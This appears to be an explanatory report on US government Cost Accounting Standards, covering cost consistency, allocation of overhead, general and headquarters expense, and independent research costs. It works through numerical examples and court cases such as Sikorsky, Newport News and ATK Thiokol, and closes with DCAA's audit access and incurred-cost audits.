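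The difficult cases depend on whether costs have the "same purpose." FindLaw's *9904.402–60 Illustrations* reproduces an example in which a plant has ten firefighters for general protection and charges them to all contracts as an indirect cost. One contract needs three more at a fixed post. The contractor may charge those three directly to that contract and also charge it a share of the ten, provided its disclosed practices show that the two groups serve different purposes and that it normally accounts for them this way.

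So a contractor's disclosure statement largely determines which of its costs count as having the same purpose. If the pump factory wrote that it charges travel directly "when significant," it could decide after each trip which customer should pay. An auditor could test every trip if the factory instead wrote that it charges travel directly when a contract requires engineers to spend more than 30 days at the customer's site. The Navy's protection under CAS 402 therefore depends heavily on how hard the auditor presses for specific wording during the adequacy review. A contractor with modified coverage has no such review, and the auditor has to work out what the contractor's practice was when it made its proposal.

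### Unallowable costs and accounting periods

The purchasing rules determine which costs are unallowable, and CAS 405 requires the contractor to identify those costs and exclude them from every bill, claim and proposal to the government. The standard covers costs that a law, regulation or contract names as unallowable and costs that both sides have agreed to treat that way. It also covers directly associated costs, which the contractor would not have incurred without the unallowable one. Entertainment is unallowable, so if a salesman from the pump factory flies to another city only to take a customer to a football game, the contractor must exclude the flight and the hotel as well as the tickets.

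A contractor must exclude unallowable costs from its bills but keep them in its allocation bases. Suppose $500,000 of the Navy's $3 million of direct labor went into a modification that the Navy never authorized and won't pay for. If that labor stays in the base, overhead remains at $1.20 for each labor dollar, and the factory must absorb the modification's $600,000 of overhead. If the factory removed the labor from the base, the rate would rise to about $1.33, and the Navy would pay about $333,000 more in overhead on its remaining work, covering part of the modification's overhead.

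CAS 405 may have much less effect on a nontraditional defense contractor, because section 1826 exempts its sales to the Defense Department from Part 31, which lists most unallowable costs. The contractor may have to exclude only costs that another law or the contract specifically disallows.

CAS 406 sets the period over which a contractor adds up its costs, normally its fiscal year. The contractor must use the same period for a cost pool and for the base used to allocate it. Without this rule, a contractor could increase the government's share of its costs by choosing a favorable period. Suppose the pump factory spends $4 million on overhead in the first half of the year, when it overhauls its machines, and $2 million in the second. The Navy's pumps account for 80 percent of direct labor in the first half and 40 percent in the second.

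Over the whole year the Navy's share is 60 percent, or $3.6 million. If the factory worked out its overhead every six months, the Navy would pay $3.2 million for the first half and $800,000 for the second, or $4 million in total. The overhaul benefits the whole year's production, so the annual figure is fairer. The standard allows some exceptions. If a department exists for only part of a year, the contractor can divide its costs among the work done in that part. The government can also agree to a different 12-month period if the contractor already uses that period to run its business.

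### The choices that remain

These rules exclude some combinations of methods but still leave a good deal of choice. Four factories could have the same workers, machines, trips and customers as the one in the example, and each could file an honest statement and follow it exactly. They could differ only in whether they divide overhead by labor dollars or machine hours, and in whether they treat all engineers' travel as direct or all of it as indirect.

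| The Navy's cost for the same pumps ($ million) | All travel indirect | All travel direct |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead divided by direct labor dollars | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Overhead divided by machine hours | 6.8 | 7.0 |

The four standards permit all four results. Even the effect of a single choice is hard to predict, because charging travel directly saves the Navy $100,000 under one base and costs it an extra $200,000 under the other. CAS 418 or the general rule that charges must follow benefits could rule out one of the two bases, but neither applies to every covered contractor. An auditor with all four disclosure statements could explain the whole difference of up to $1.8 million.

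## How shared costs are divided among contracts

For contractors with full coverage, three more standards narrow the choices that the consistency rules leave open. CAS 418 covers a plant's shared costs, such as electricity and supervisors. CAS 410 covers the plant's general management, and CAS 403 covers the costs that a headquarters passes down to its segments. According to the CohnReznick collection, the Board started with headquarters costs, issuing CAS 403 in 1972, CAS 410 in 1976 and CAS 418 in 1980.

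Under all three standards, a contract should bear part of a cost only if the contract benefited from the cost or caused it. A federal appeals court explained this test in *Rice v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (OpenJurist), a dispute over CAS 410. The three also now cover some of what the rescinded standards covered. For example, according to the accounting firm Aprio, paid leave now falls under GAAP and five of the remaining standards, including these three.

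### Two contracts in one plant

Suppose a plant has two contracts. Under contract A, it uses automatic machines to cut radar housings from expensive alloy, and the Air Force reimburses the cost. Under contract B, its workers assemble control panels by hand for an airline, which pays a fixed price. Contract A runs for several years and is worth more than $100 million, so the plant has full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards.

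| Costs for the year ($ million) | Contract A (Air Force) | Contract B (airline) | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labor | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Materials | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Overhead | ? | ? | 60 |
| General and administrative expense | ? | ? | 20 |
| **Total** | **?** | **?** | **170** |

The plant must divide $80 million, nearly half of its costs, between the two contracts. If it spreads the overhead by direct labor dollars, each dollar of labor carries $1.50 of overhead, so A's share is $15 million and B's is $45 million. If it uses machine hours instead, A accounts for 60 percent of them, so its share is $36 million and B's is $24 million. The plant's total is the same either way, but the Air Force pays $21 million more when the overhead is divided by machine hours.

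### Overhead pools and their bases

CAS 418 requires a plant to have a written policy on which costs are direct and which are indirect, and to group its indirect costs into homogeneous pools. A pool is homogeneous if its significant activities all have the same or a similar causal or beneficial link to the contracts. A mixed pool can also qualify as homogeneous if dividing each activity's costs separately would give nearly the same result.

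*Part 9904*, the part of the federal regulations that contains the standards, includes an example much like this plant. A contractor puts the indirect costs of machining and assembly into a single overhead pool. Because the two activities relate to its contracts in different ways, and allocating their costs separately would give a significantly different result, the contractor must set up a pool for each.

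Suppose $40 million of the plant's overhead comes from the machine shop and $20 million from assembly. The machine shop's overhead is mostly depreciation, power and repairs, so the plant divides it by machine hours and charges Contract A $24 million for its 60 percent of those hours. The assembly overhead is mostly supervisors' pay, so the plant divides it by labor and charges A $5 million for its quarter of the assembly labor. Contract A's total is $29 million. Dividing all the overhead by labor would charge it $15 million, and dividing it all by machine hours would charge it $36 million, but neither method complies with CAS 418.

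The right base depends on what a pool contains. If a material amount of the pool is the cost of managing or supervising direct labor or the handling of direct materials, nobody can trace that cost exactly to contracts, and the base must represent the activity being supervised. The base is normally labor hours or labor dollars, whichever is more likely to rise and fall with the pool. Machine hours suit a pool that is mostly facility costs, units of output suit a plant that makes comparable items, and material cost suits a pool for material-related work.

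The contractor must include every significant element of the base it chooses. In one of the Board's examples, a machine shop breaks the standard because its base leaves out the labor for work it sometimes does for other departments.

Pools with little supervision in them, such as those for company aircraft or building upkeep, follow an order of preference:

1. a measure of the resources each contract or department consumes, such as flight hours;
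2. if that is unavailable or impractical, a measure of the pool's output, such as square feet of space provided;
3. if neither is practical, a surrogate that varies with the services received, which usually measures the activity of whoever receives them.

Even a measure of output can divide costs inaccurately if some units cost more than others. Suppose the plant's building costs $6 million a year, of which $4.5 million is for 100,000 square feet of factory floor and $1.5 million is for 100,000 square feet of warehouse. The machine shop occupies 20,000 square feet of factory and 60,000 of warehouse, or 40 percent of the space, so its share by floor area alone would be $2.4 million. But a square foot of factory costs three times as much as a square foot of warehouse, and weighting the space by cost reduces the machine shop's share to $1.8 million. CAS 418 requires such a correction when the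 difference is material. Here it moves $600,000 from the machine shop's pool, of which the Air Force pays 60 percent, to the assembly pool, of which it pays 25 percent, so the Air Force pays $210,000 less.

### The Sikorsky case

The helicopter maker Sikorsky fought the government for years over how it divided its overhead for handling materials among contracts. The Federal Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, observed that a contractor could ideally divide such costs in proportion to the price of the materials each contract uses. Sikorsky had concluded that this would distort the result, because the government required it to use large amounts of government-supplied materials, which needed handling but added little or nothing to Sikorsky's own material costs. It therefore divided the overhead in proportion to direct labor.

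A 2004 audit reported that Sikorsky's method of dividing shared costs might not comply with CAS 418, and Sikorsky changed the method again in 2006. Inside Government Contracts (2015), a law firm's blog, recounts that a new contracting officer then accepted the 2006 method but claimed $80 million for 1999 to 2005. The government lost at trial in *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation v. United States* (Court of Federal Claims, 2013) and again on appeal.

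Only pools without a material amount of supervision may use a surrogate. According to Crowell's *Federal Circuit Drops Bombshells on CDA Statute of Limitations* (2014), a law firm's bulletin, the appeals court decided that the pool met this condition because managers and supervisors made up only 7 to 14 percent of the relevant workforce. The judges had some doubt that labor was a good surrogate merely because it had risen and fallen with the overhead from year to year, but the government's lawyer would not argue the point and the court left it undecided.

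Sikorsky therefore kept the money without any court finding that its base was the best one, or even a good one. The standard sets no percentage for a "material amount", and the government has to prove a violation. To do that, an auditor needs to show more than that another base would follow the causes of the costs more closely.

### Predetermined costs

When the Cost Accounting Standards Board rescinded CAS 407 in the autumn of 2026, it moved a few of that standard's rules into CAS 418 (*Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, 2026). Many manufacturers charge labor and materials to contracts at predetermined costs and later distribute the difference from actual costs, called a variance. A contractor must still track variances for each production unit, a group of activities with similar inputs or outputs.

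Suppose labor costs $2 million more than planned in a department that works only on the airline's panels. If the plant spread this variance over all its labor, the Air Force would pay a quarter of it, or $500,000. If the plant keeps a separate record for the department, the whole $2 million stays with the airline's contract. One commenter wanted the Board to drop the requirement for separate records, but the Board refused because GAAP has no concept of a production unit.

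### General and administrative expense

The plant manager, accountants and legal department serve the whole plant, so their costs are general and administrative expenses. CAS 410 requires the plant to put these expenses in a separate pool and divide them only among its final cost objectives, using a base that represents the plant's total activity for the year. Contractors can choose from three bases.

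Total cost input is everything the plant spends on production, excluding general and administrative expense. If the plant had divided all its overhead by labor dollars, A's input would be $55 million out of $150 million, and its share of the $20 million pool would be $7.33 million. Value-added cost input also leaves out materials and subcontracts, so A would have $25 million out of $100 million and be charged $5 million. The plant can also use a single element, such as direct labor dollars. A would again be charged $5 million, because dividing overhead by labor dollars gives each contract the same share of value added as of labor.

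With two overhead pools, as CAS 418 requires, A's input is $69 million on the first base and $39 million on the second. General and administrative expense then adds $9.2 million or $7.8 million, respectively.

| Contract A's full cost ($ million) | Total cost input | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| All overhead by labor dollars | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| Separate pools for machining and assembly | 78.2 | 76.8 |
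| All overhead by machine hours | 86.1 | 85.2 |

Contract B's cost is always $170 million minus Contract A's. The treatment of overhead changes the Air Force's bill by up to $25 million, while the choice between these two bases for general and administrative expense changes it by at most $2.3 million. CAS 418 rules out the top and bottom rows, and the remaining rows differ by only $1.4 million.

That argument is about materials. The airline could say that the plant's accountants take about as long to pay a $20 million invoice for alloy as a $2 million one, so total cost input charges the Air Force's contract for management it never received. The plant could answer that large purchases occupy managers with negotiations, legal risk and borrowing. Under CAS 410, total cost input is "generally acceptable," but the contractor must use value added where including materials and subcontracts would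 significantly distort the result and labor is not the only significant measure of activity. A single element, such as labor, is inappropriate as the base if it is an insignificant part of some contracts' costs.

A contract appeals board held that the choice of base depends on which one best represents total activity in the particular business, according to GovCWiki's *Total Cost Input (TCI) vs. Value Added (VA)*. It rejected the idea that total cost input is the default, though the wording might suggest it. The board called it fallacious to assume that each dollar of materials causes as much general expense as a dollar of labor or overhead.

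Total cost input was once the most common base, but according to Redstone GCI, a consultancy, many contractors have moved to value added because they now subcontract so much of their work. The plant in the example would not want to switch, since value added would move cost from the Air Force to the airline.

CAS 410 also allows some costs that do not belong in the general expense pool to stay there. In one of the Board's examples, a business has been including the cost of a scientific computer used mostly for research. That cost may stay in the pool unless a base other than cost input would better measure its link to the work. An AI developer's shared computers would raise the same question on a far larger scale.

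### Headquarters costs

The plant belongs to a company with several segments and annual revenue of $400 million. CAS 403 requires the company's headquarters to charge each expense directly to a segment wherever that is practical. The headquarters must group other significant expenses into pools and divide each pool among the segments in proportion to a suitable base. It might divide the cost of a central purchasing office by the number of orders the office processes for each segment, and the cost of the executives who set manufacturing policy by each segment's manufacturing labor. The cost of managing a particular group of segments goes only to that group.

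A segment that lost money can still bear part of a company's state income tax. Most states tax a fraction of the company's total income, using a formula that does not include the profits of individual segments, so the Board has told contractors to divide these taxes among segments by the same factors the state uses.

The remaining costs, called residual expenses, are those of managing the company as a whole. eCFR's *9904.403-40 Fundamental requirement*, the online text of the rule, gives the pay of the chief executive and the chief financial officer as typical examples. The company may divide these expenses using any base that represents the segments' total activity, unless they exceed a threshold, in which case it must use a fixed formula. The threshold is the sum of 3.35 percent of the previous year's revenue up to $100 million, 0.95 percent of the part between $100 million and $300 million,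 0.30 percent of the part between $300 million and $3 billion, and 0.20 percent of anything beyond that.

For this company the three parts that apply come to $3.35 million, $1.9 million and $0.3 million, or $5.55 million in all. Its residual expenses are $8 million, so it must use the formula, which averages three percentages:

| Factor | The plant ($ million) | Whole company ($ million) | The plant's share |
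|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Revenue | 180 | 400 | 45% |
| Tangible assets and inventories | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| **Average** | | | **30%** |

The plant's share is $2.4 million. This is part of the $20 million in its general and administrative pool, which is divided between the two contracts.

The percentages that trigger the formula have been the same since at least 1992, although Cost Accounting Standards Board staff asked in a paper (2008) whether they needed revision. Because the percentages fall as revenue rises, inflation alone can bring a company closer to having to use the formula. If inflation doubles a company's revenue and residual expenses, the expenses remain the same share of revenue but the trigger percentage falls, so the company moves closer to the trigger or past it.

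### Costs without a single cause

The causal test works well for the machine shop's electricity, but badly when one expense serves two contracts at once, when nobody uses what the money bought, or when the company is paying for an executive's attention. In those cases, the standards set a convention for dividing the cost.

The Board's example of a joint cost is a flight on a company aircraft. The manager of one contract arranges the trip, and the manager of another hears about it and goes along. The first contract caused the whole cost, since the plane would have flown anyway, but both contracts benefited. The contractor divides the cost between them and the Board approves, which gives benefit priority over cause. The standard requires a reasonable proportion but does not specify one.

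Departments that serve each other create a circular problem. Suppose the plant's maintenance crew costs $4 million and its computer department $2 million. The crew does 20 percent of its work for the computer department, 50 percent for the machine shop and 30 percent for assembly. The computer department does 10 percent of its work for the crew, 30 percent for the machine shop and 60 percent for assembly. The full cost of each now depends on the other. If M is the crew's full cost and C the computer department's, in millions of dollars, then:

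M = 4 + 0.1C  
C = 2 + 0.2M

The solution is about 4.29 for M and 2.86 for C, and the machine shop's share of the two is $3.0 million. Many accountants avoid the equations by distributing one department's costs first and then charging nothing back to it. The machine shop's share is then $2.93 million if the crew goes first and about $3.23 million if the computer department does. The choice of order changes the Air Force's cost by only about $100,000, which is a good reason not to litigate it. CAS 418 accepts both the equations and the sequential method.

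Idle capacity can cost far more. Suppose the machine shop could run for 100,000 hours a year but works 36,000 hours for the Air Force and 24,000 for the airline. The plant could set a rate of $400 an hour, based on full capacity, and charge the Air Force $14.4 million. That would leave $16 million of the $40 million pool uncharged to any contract. CAS 418 allows the government and the contractor to agree on such a rate, but if the leftover is material, the plant must divide it among the contracts in proportion to what it has already charged them. The Air Force then pays another $9.6 million, which brings its share back to $24 million.

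Under this rule, whoever uses the machines also pays for their idle hours, unless the purchasing rules make part of the cost unallowable. If the airline cut its order the next year and used only 4,000 hours, the Air Force's share of the pool would rise from 60 to 90 percent, or from $24 million to $36 million, for the same work. One could as easily attribute the increase to the airline's smaller order or to the company's purchase of too many machines. The main remedy within the standard is a special allocation, in which the government and the contractor agree to charge a contract according to the benefit it received. The contractor can refuse, and in this case it would lose money by agreeing.

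Executives' time is even harder to allocate, because even a perfect record of it would not settle who benefited from a decision about the whole company. Suppose the chief executive earns $1 million. The formula allocates $300,000 of that to the plant, and with two overhead pools and total cost input, $138,000 of the plant's share reaches the Air Force. That amount would be the same if the chief executive spent half the year rescuing the radar contract, because it depends only on payroll, revenue, assets and the plant's own cost base. Here too, both sides can agree to a special allocation based on the recorded or estimated effort devoted to the segment. One may be justified, for example, if the segment relies unusually heavily on headquarters or has unusually little contact with it.

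The Board's early research covered home offices at 40 companies. In its explanatory note in GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 403*, the Board says it imposed one technique on large residual expenses for the sake of "reducing controversy and avoiding inequity," and it calls the three-factor formula superior to the alternatives. It never claimed to have discovered how executives' costs arise. The formula gives equal weight to a company's employees, volume of business and invested capital, but the standard doesn't explain why the three should count equally. Dividing the costs by revenue alone would have charged the plant $3.6 million, and dividing them by assets alone would have charged it $1.2 million.

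The equal weights are defensible because an auditor can check them. Payroll, revenue and assets come from records the company keeps for other purposes, and two auditors with the same records will get the same answer. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (2025) removed the standard's own definition of revenue, and since October 2025 the formula has used revenue as companies report it under GAAP.

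But a company can still arrange its affairs to suit a fixed formula. Under the same 2025 rule, the asset factor includes property held on a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, but not property on an ordinary operating lease. If the plant sold $20 million of its buildings and rented them back on an operating lease, its share of the company's assets would eventually fall from 15 percent to under 6 percent. Its share of the residual expenses would fall from $2.4 million to about $2.15 million, even though the chief executive would have spent no less time on the plant.

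## How research costs are classified and charged

The government pays differently for an engineer's work on a customer's design and her work on an idea that her employer hopes to sell later, although her salary looks the same in the payroll records. Accountants can trace a machine shop's electricity to contracts without knowing the purpose of the work, but they need to know it to charge the engineer's time correctly.

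### Four areas and two exclusions

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* defines independent research and development as a contractor's projects in four areas: basic research, applied research, development, and studies of which new systems or improvements are worth pursuing. The definition excludes work sponsored by a grant or "required in the performance of a contract." The same exclusions apply to bid and proposal costs, which a company incurs in preparing offers.

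Work counts as development rather than applied research if its "principal aim" is to design or test a specific product for sale. An auditor would find this aim hard to check, but the classification affects little money because the government repays both kinds of work on the same terms. The exclusion for contract work affects far more money.

### Project by project

The CAS Board issued CAS 420, its standard on these costs, in 1979. The Board's note in GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420* traces the standard to GAO's 1970 study, which referred to problems in how contractors defined research, charged costs to research projects and allocated those costs.

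Under the central rule, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Fundamental requirement*, a contractor records the costs of each research project separately. An engineer's hour on a research project includes a share of the engineering department's overhead, as an hour on a contract would. The contractor then combines the costs of all the projects, which exclude only general and administrative expense, in a pool. A headquarters allocates its research pool to segments according to which of them benefit from the research or cause its costs. A segment normally divides its pool among all its contracts, using the same base it uses to allocate general and administrative expense. If a project clearly benefits another segment or the whole company, the contractor charges the cost there instead.

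Every contract in the segment therefore bears part of the research cost, including contracts unrelated to the research. The research rules also apply more widely than those on overhead. The acquisition regulation incorporates CAS 420, with small changes for contractors without full coverage, so company size makes no difference, according to Redstone GCI. The pump factory, which is not subject to CAS 418, would have to follow CAS 420. Section 1826 exempts nontraditional defense contractors' sales to the Defense Department from the part of the regulation that contains this rule.

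### The gain from relabeling

The plant that makes radar housings for the Air Force at cost also makes control panels for an airline at a fixed price. Suppose the airline's price includes $2 million for designing a new panel, but the design costs $5 million. If the plant charges the full design cost to the airline's contract, it loses $3 million.

If it calls the extra $3 million independent research, both contracts share the cost. With separate overhead pools and total cost input as the base, the Air Force pays about 45 percent, or about $1.4 million, toward a panel it never ordered. The plant's loss shrinks to about $1.6 million. The engineers did the work on the dates they recorded, so only the project number on their time sheets is wrong.

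The gain grows with the government's share of the business. A company that does 90 percent of its work for the Navy at cost could pass on roughly 90 percent of such an overrun.

How a research cost is classified also affects who may use the results. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2006) explains that independent research counts as a private expense even when the government repays part of it, so the government gets no license to the data. But the government does get a license to inventions that a contractor makes while performing a government contract.

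### The disputed phrase

Until 1971 the military's purchasing rules excluded from independent research only work that a contract, grant or other arrangement "sponsored." The committee in charge of the rules proposed also excluding work "in support of" a contract. Defense and space companies objected that this was too broad, and the committee settled on "required in the performance of." The companies then asked for "specifically required by contract provisions," and the committee refused. When GAO's head asked for words that covered work "implicitly required," the committee again left the text unchanged. The CAS Board copied "required in the performance of" into CAS 420 without explaining it.

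The disagreement continued inside the government. GAO reported in 1974 that Pratt & Whitney had charged design work on commercial aircraft engines to independent research while it held contracts to deliver those engines. In 1977 GAO reported that contractors would not certify that their research programs excluded implicitly required work, because they thought almost any work might qualify. The Defense Department sided with the contractors on the wording. For decades, contractors could find official support for whichever reading suited them, and two courts eventually adopted different readings.

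### The Newport News tankers

Newport News Shipbuilding earned between 85 and 99 percent of its yearly revenue from the Navy, mostly under contracts whose price depended on its costs. In the early 1990s it tried to return to commercial shipbuilding with an oil tanker called the Double Eagle. The federal district court for eastern Virginia described what happened next in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (2003).

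On October 31, 1994, the company signed contracts with four affiliates of Eletson, a Greek shipping firm, to build each of them one tanker for $36 million. A spreadsheet from around the time the price was first agreed put the cost at about $59 million a ship if the company built six, or $45 million after a hoped-for grant, productivity gains and other savings. Two days after signing, the company set up accounts for the ships, with an instruction to charge the detailed design to independent research instead of to those accounts. The early estimate had allowed 120,000 engineering hours for the first Eletson ship, but a budget from May 1995 allowed 10,000.

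The company later signed five more tanker contracts with another buyer, Van Ommeren, and treated the design the same way. In all, it charged about $74 million to independent research, most of which reached the Navy as overhead. By the government's count, only 12 percent of the engineering hours went to the ship contracts.

Newport News answered that it had been designing a class of tankers to sell to many buyers, and that each contract should bear only the cost of adapting the class design. The government called this a way to move losses from commercial contracts to the Navy. The project's paperwork was of limited help because the company had changed it. In May 1994 the project's stated objective was to complete a preliminary design. Three weeks after the Eletson contracts, the company widened this to a complete design with detail drawings, and the following March it added the word "class"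 to the project's title. Under CAS 420, contractors collect costs by project, but they also write the project descriptions and can revise them.

Judge Ellis could rule on most of the money without deciding what the company had intended. He held that work is "required in the performance of a contract" if the contractor needs it to perform the contract, whether or not the contract mentions it. Design work before the signing could be independent research, but any later design work that the ships needed belonged to the contracts, even if it also served a class of ships. He reasoned that under the company's reading, a contractor could leave the design out of a commercial contract and pass the design cost to the government. He also asked why it should matter that Newport News had used four contracts, instead of one, for four ships.

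The company would probably have lost on the narrower reading too. The contracts required it to "design, construct, equip and complete" each tanker, and Eletson's price expressly included the cost of basic designs. The judge left for trial how much of the $74 million was improper and whether the company had knowingly made false claims. The shipbuilder's new owner then settled this case and an unrelated one for $80 million, according to the Justice Department's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S*. MarineLink reported that $60 million of that was for the research charges.

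### The Castor rocket motor

ATK Thiokol made strap-on rocket motors for government and commercial buyers. In 1995 it decided that one of them, the Castor IVA-XL, would sell better after a technical upgrade and a test firing. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries expressed interest the next year. It was willing to pay for fitting the motor to Japanese launch vehicles but refused to pay for the general upgrade. The final contract, signed in October 1998, set a price for each upgraded motor and a price for the fitting, and included no payment for the upgrade.

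ATK charged the upgrade to independent research and told the government so in 1997. Under its disclosed practice, ATK treated research as an indirect cost unless a contract specifically required it or paid for it, or it had no foreseeable benefit beyond one cost objective. The Defense Department had reviewed this practice periodically since 1990 and found it proper. But in 1999 a contracting officer rejected the charge because ATK could not have delivered the motors to Mitsubishi without the upgrade.

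ATK won at trial in 2005. According to Mondaq (2005), the trial court interpreted the contract to determine what the parties had intended. ATK also won the appeal, *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2010), in the Federal Circuit. The judges found the disputed phrase ambiguous and its history inconclusive, so they relied on its use in the definition of bid and proposal costs. An official interpretation of CAS 402 already separated proposals that a contract "specifically required" from all others, and the court saw no reason to read the same words differently for research.

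The government warned that contractors would "game the system" by moving commercial costs into research accounts. The court replied that the government's rule would charge the whole development cost of a new product to whichever customer signed first. This is a real defect in the rule, which the Virginia court had adopted, because the first tanker or motor would nearly always lose money. The risk of abuse remains, though, because a customer paying a fixed price for a finished product has little reason to care whether the contract mentions the design, so the contractor can often choose the wording.

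### What the contract demands

The two rulings differ over one kind of work.

| Research done after the contract is signed | Virginia court, 2003 | Federal Circuit, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract specifically requires it | Contract cost | Contract cost |
| The contract doesn't mention it, but the contractor can't deliver without it | Contract cost | Can be independent research |
| The contractor could deliver without it | Can be independent research | Can be independent research |

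The Federal Circuit noted that even for work in the first row, a contractor's disclosed practices may let it treat the work as an indirect cost of a whole product line, though not as independent research. The court's reading governs contractors' own claims against the government, but it did not overturn the Virginia ruling, because appeals in fraud suits go to other courts.

The facts explain much of the difference in outcome. ATK had planned its upgrade before Mitsubishi appeared, Mitsubishi had refused in negotiation to pay for it, and ATK had told the government how it would charge the cost. Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005) cited the two cases as proof that bad facts make bad law. Under the Federal Circuit's test, the words "design, construct, equip and complete" would still have defeated much of Newport News's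 claim.

Both courts first established what the contractor owed its customer and then asked whether the research was part of it. Neither treated the engineers' account of their purpose as decisive. In the Virginia case, whether a true class design existed mattered only for work that the ships did not need. An auditor can apply such a test because a second party signed the contract, usually before most of the money was spent, and the contractor can't revise it alone as it can a project description. A company that pays for its own research, as an AI developer may do with safety work, has no such contract for an auditor to check its description against.

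### The amounts, and whether they serve defense

For fiscal year 2023, contractors incurred $7.87 billion in allowable independent research costs and $4.11 billion in allowable bid and proposal costs, according to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). Together these made up 8.2 percent of the contractors' indirect costs. The figures count only companies that itemized these costs in their yearly claims. The government paid less than these totals because commercial contracts carried part of the cost. In a 2020 podcast, GAO put the Defense Department's reimbursement for independent research at about $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

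The department's test for whether it will pay for such research is loose. Before 1991, a project needed a potential relationship to a military function. The rules that the Virginia court quoted in 2003 required only that it be of potential interest to the department, and the listed purposes included making American industry more competitive. Research on a better oil tanker could pass that test, which is one reason the dispute was over the contracts and not the tanker's military value.

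GAO applied a stricter test in *Defense Science and Technology* in 2020. Nearly 40 percent of the projects that contractors completed in 2018 matched the department's modernization priorities for that year, and most of the work aimed at incremental improvement. GAO counted projects, so the finding doesn't show what share of the money went to the priorities. GAO also found that the department left these projects out of its strategic planning for science and technology and lacked data on their key attributes. The department accepted GAO's recommendation that its research officials review the projects every year.

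The Lexington Institute's *Five Ways GAO Fails To Understand Defense Industry Independent R&D* objected that the priorities did not exist when the companies began the projects, and that GAO had not looked at secret research. The first objection is a fair reason not to read the 40 percent as a failure by contractors, but it has no bearing on the gaps in the department's own planning and data.

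## What government auditors may see and how they test it

A rule that assigns an engineer's hours to a contract or to research is useful only if someone can check how she spent them. DCAA does most of this checking for the Defense Department. Its auditors can see much more of a contractor's books than an investor can, but their access rights depend on the type of contract. They oversee about 9,000 contractors, by DCAA's count, so they must choose what to test.

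### Advisers in the factory

The Defense Department created DCAA in 1965 to consolidate its contract audits, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025). The agency's director reports to the department's Comptroller, its chief financial officer, not to the officials who buy weapons. Its auditors examine contractors' accounting systems, estimates and bills, but they do not audit the department itself and have no say in which company wins a contract.

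Auditors' findings are advisory. If an auditor concludes that the pump factory overcharged the Navy, the contracting officer decides what to do about it. As a small exception, DCAA can sometimes set a contractor's final overhead rates itself for low-risk claims that it closes without an audit.

In fiscal year 2024, DCAA had 3,956 employees, including 3,469 auditors. About 130 of its roughly 220 offices were on contractors' premises. Four divisions each covered one or two of the largest defense companies, such as Boeing or Northrop Grumman, with about 300 people per division at those companies' main sites. Three regional divisions covered other contractors, and a separate one handled classified work. Auditors who work in a plant all year learn where its costs arise and whom to ask about them, but they could become reluctant to challenge people they see every day. That risk is one reason to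 keep the agency outside the buying organization.

DCAA told Congress in March 2025 that it could no longer afford the leases, utilities and equipment this structure required. In October 2025 it replaced the eight divisions with three, named Air, Land and Sea after the military capabilities they support. According to DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis*, most of the classified work moved into the new divisions, while headquarters took over the most secret programs. The agency also set up a central team for certain high-priority audits, including audits for defective cost or pricing data. It had 3,778 authorized positions that year and had lost staff to a government program that encouraged resignations.

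### The right to see the books

DCAA's access starts with a standard audit-and-records clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which large negotiated contracts normally include. If the price depends on the contractor's costs, the clause lets the contracting officer and authorized representatives, such as DCAA's auditors, examine the paper and electronic records needed to support claimed costs and inspect the contractor's plant at reasonable times. If the contractor submitted certified cost or pricing data, they may examine the records behind those figures even when the final price is fixed. The contractor generally has to keep its records until three years after final payment.

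These rights also cover records of a contractor's other business, because the government pays a share of common costs. To check that the Navy should bear 60 percent of the pump factory's overhead, an auditor needs to know the direct labor spent on the shipping line's pumps as well as on the Navy's. But the clause, like the standards, does not normally apply to commercial purchases, such as ordinary subscriptions sold by an AI developer.

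A federal statute gives the department similar rights to examine contractors' records. Since 1985, it has also let DCAA's director subpoena documents, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

In 1988, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit decided two cases about the limits of DCAA's subpoena power, both involving Newport News Shipbuilding. In the first, DCAA sought the company's internal audit reports, and the court refused to enforce the subpoena. It held that the power covered objective, factual records of costs charged to government contracts, but not internal audit reports, which also contain employees' opinions about how well the company works.

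In the second case, DCAA asked for the company's tax returns, its financial statements and the schedules behind them. The court allowed this because the records could help verify the company's claimed costs, even though the company had not prepared them for a government contract. Letting auditors compare these records makes it harder for a contractor to report different totals to the Navy and the tax authorities.

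The distinction between facts and opinions can keep useful information from government auditors. An internal report may identify exactly which department charges its time to the wrong contract, something an outside auditor could take months to discover. But if the government could read every such report, companies might commission fewer of them or write them less frankly.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress ordered DCAA to document why it needs each internal audit report it requests and how the contractor responds. DCAA may use the reports only to evaluate a contractor's internal controls and business systems. Congress assumed that auditors would request internal reports but did not change the subpoena statute, so a contractor that refuses can still rely on the first 1988 ruling, at least in the Fourth Circuit.

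### One year's claim

An incurred cost audit examines what a contractor says it spent in a year on contracts whose price depends on costs. The plant that makes radar housings for the Air Force and control panels for an airline has one such contract. After the year ends, the plant normally has six months to submit its costs, with a signed certificate that the indirect costs in it are allowable. If it uses separate overhead pools and total cost input, it claims $78.2 million:

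| Claimed for the Air Force contract ($ million) | Amount | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labor | 10.0 | Time records, payroll, pay rates |
| Materials | 30.0 | Invoices, deliveries, use of the alloy on this contract |
| Machining overhead | 24.0 | Contents of the pool, count of machine hours |
| Assembly overhead | 5.0 | Contents of the pool, completeness of the labor base |
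| General and administrative expense | 9.2 | Unallowable costs, completeness of the cost base |
| **Total** | **78.2** | |

DCAA has 60 days to decide whether the submission is adequate, meaning complete enough to audit. If schedules are missing or the figures do not add up, the agency returns it for correction, which can happen several times. The one-year deadline for the audit starts only when DCAA has an adequate submission, so a contractor with poor records can delay its own audit.

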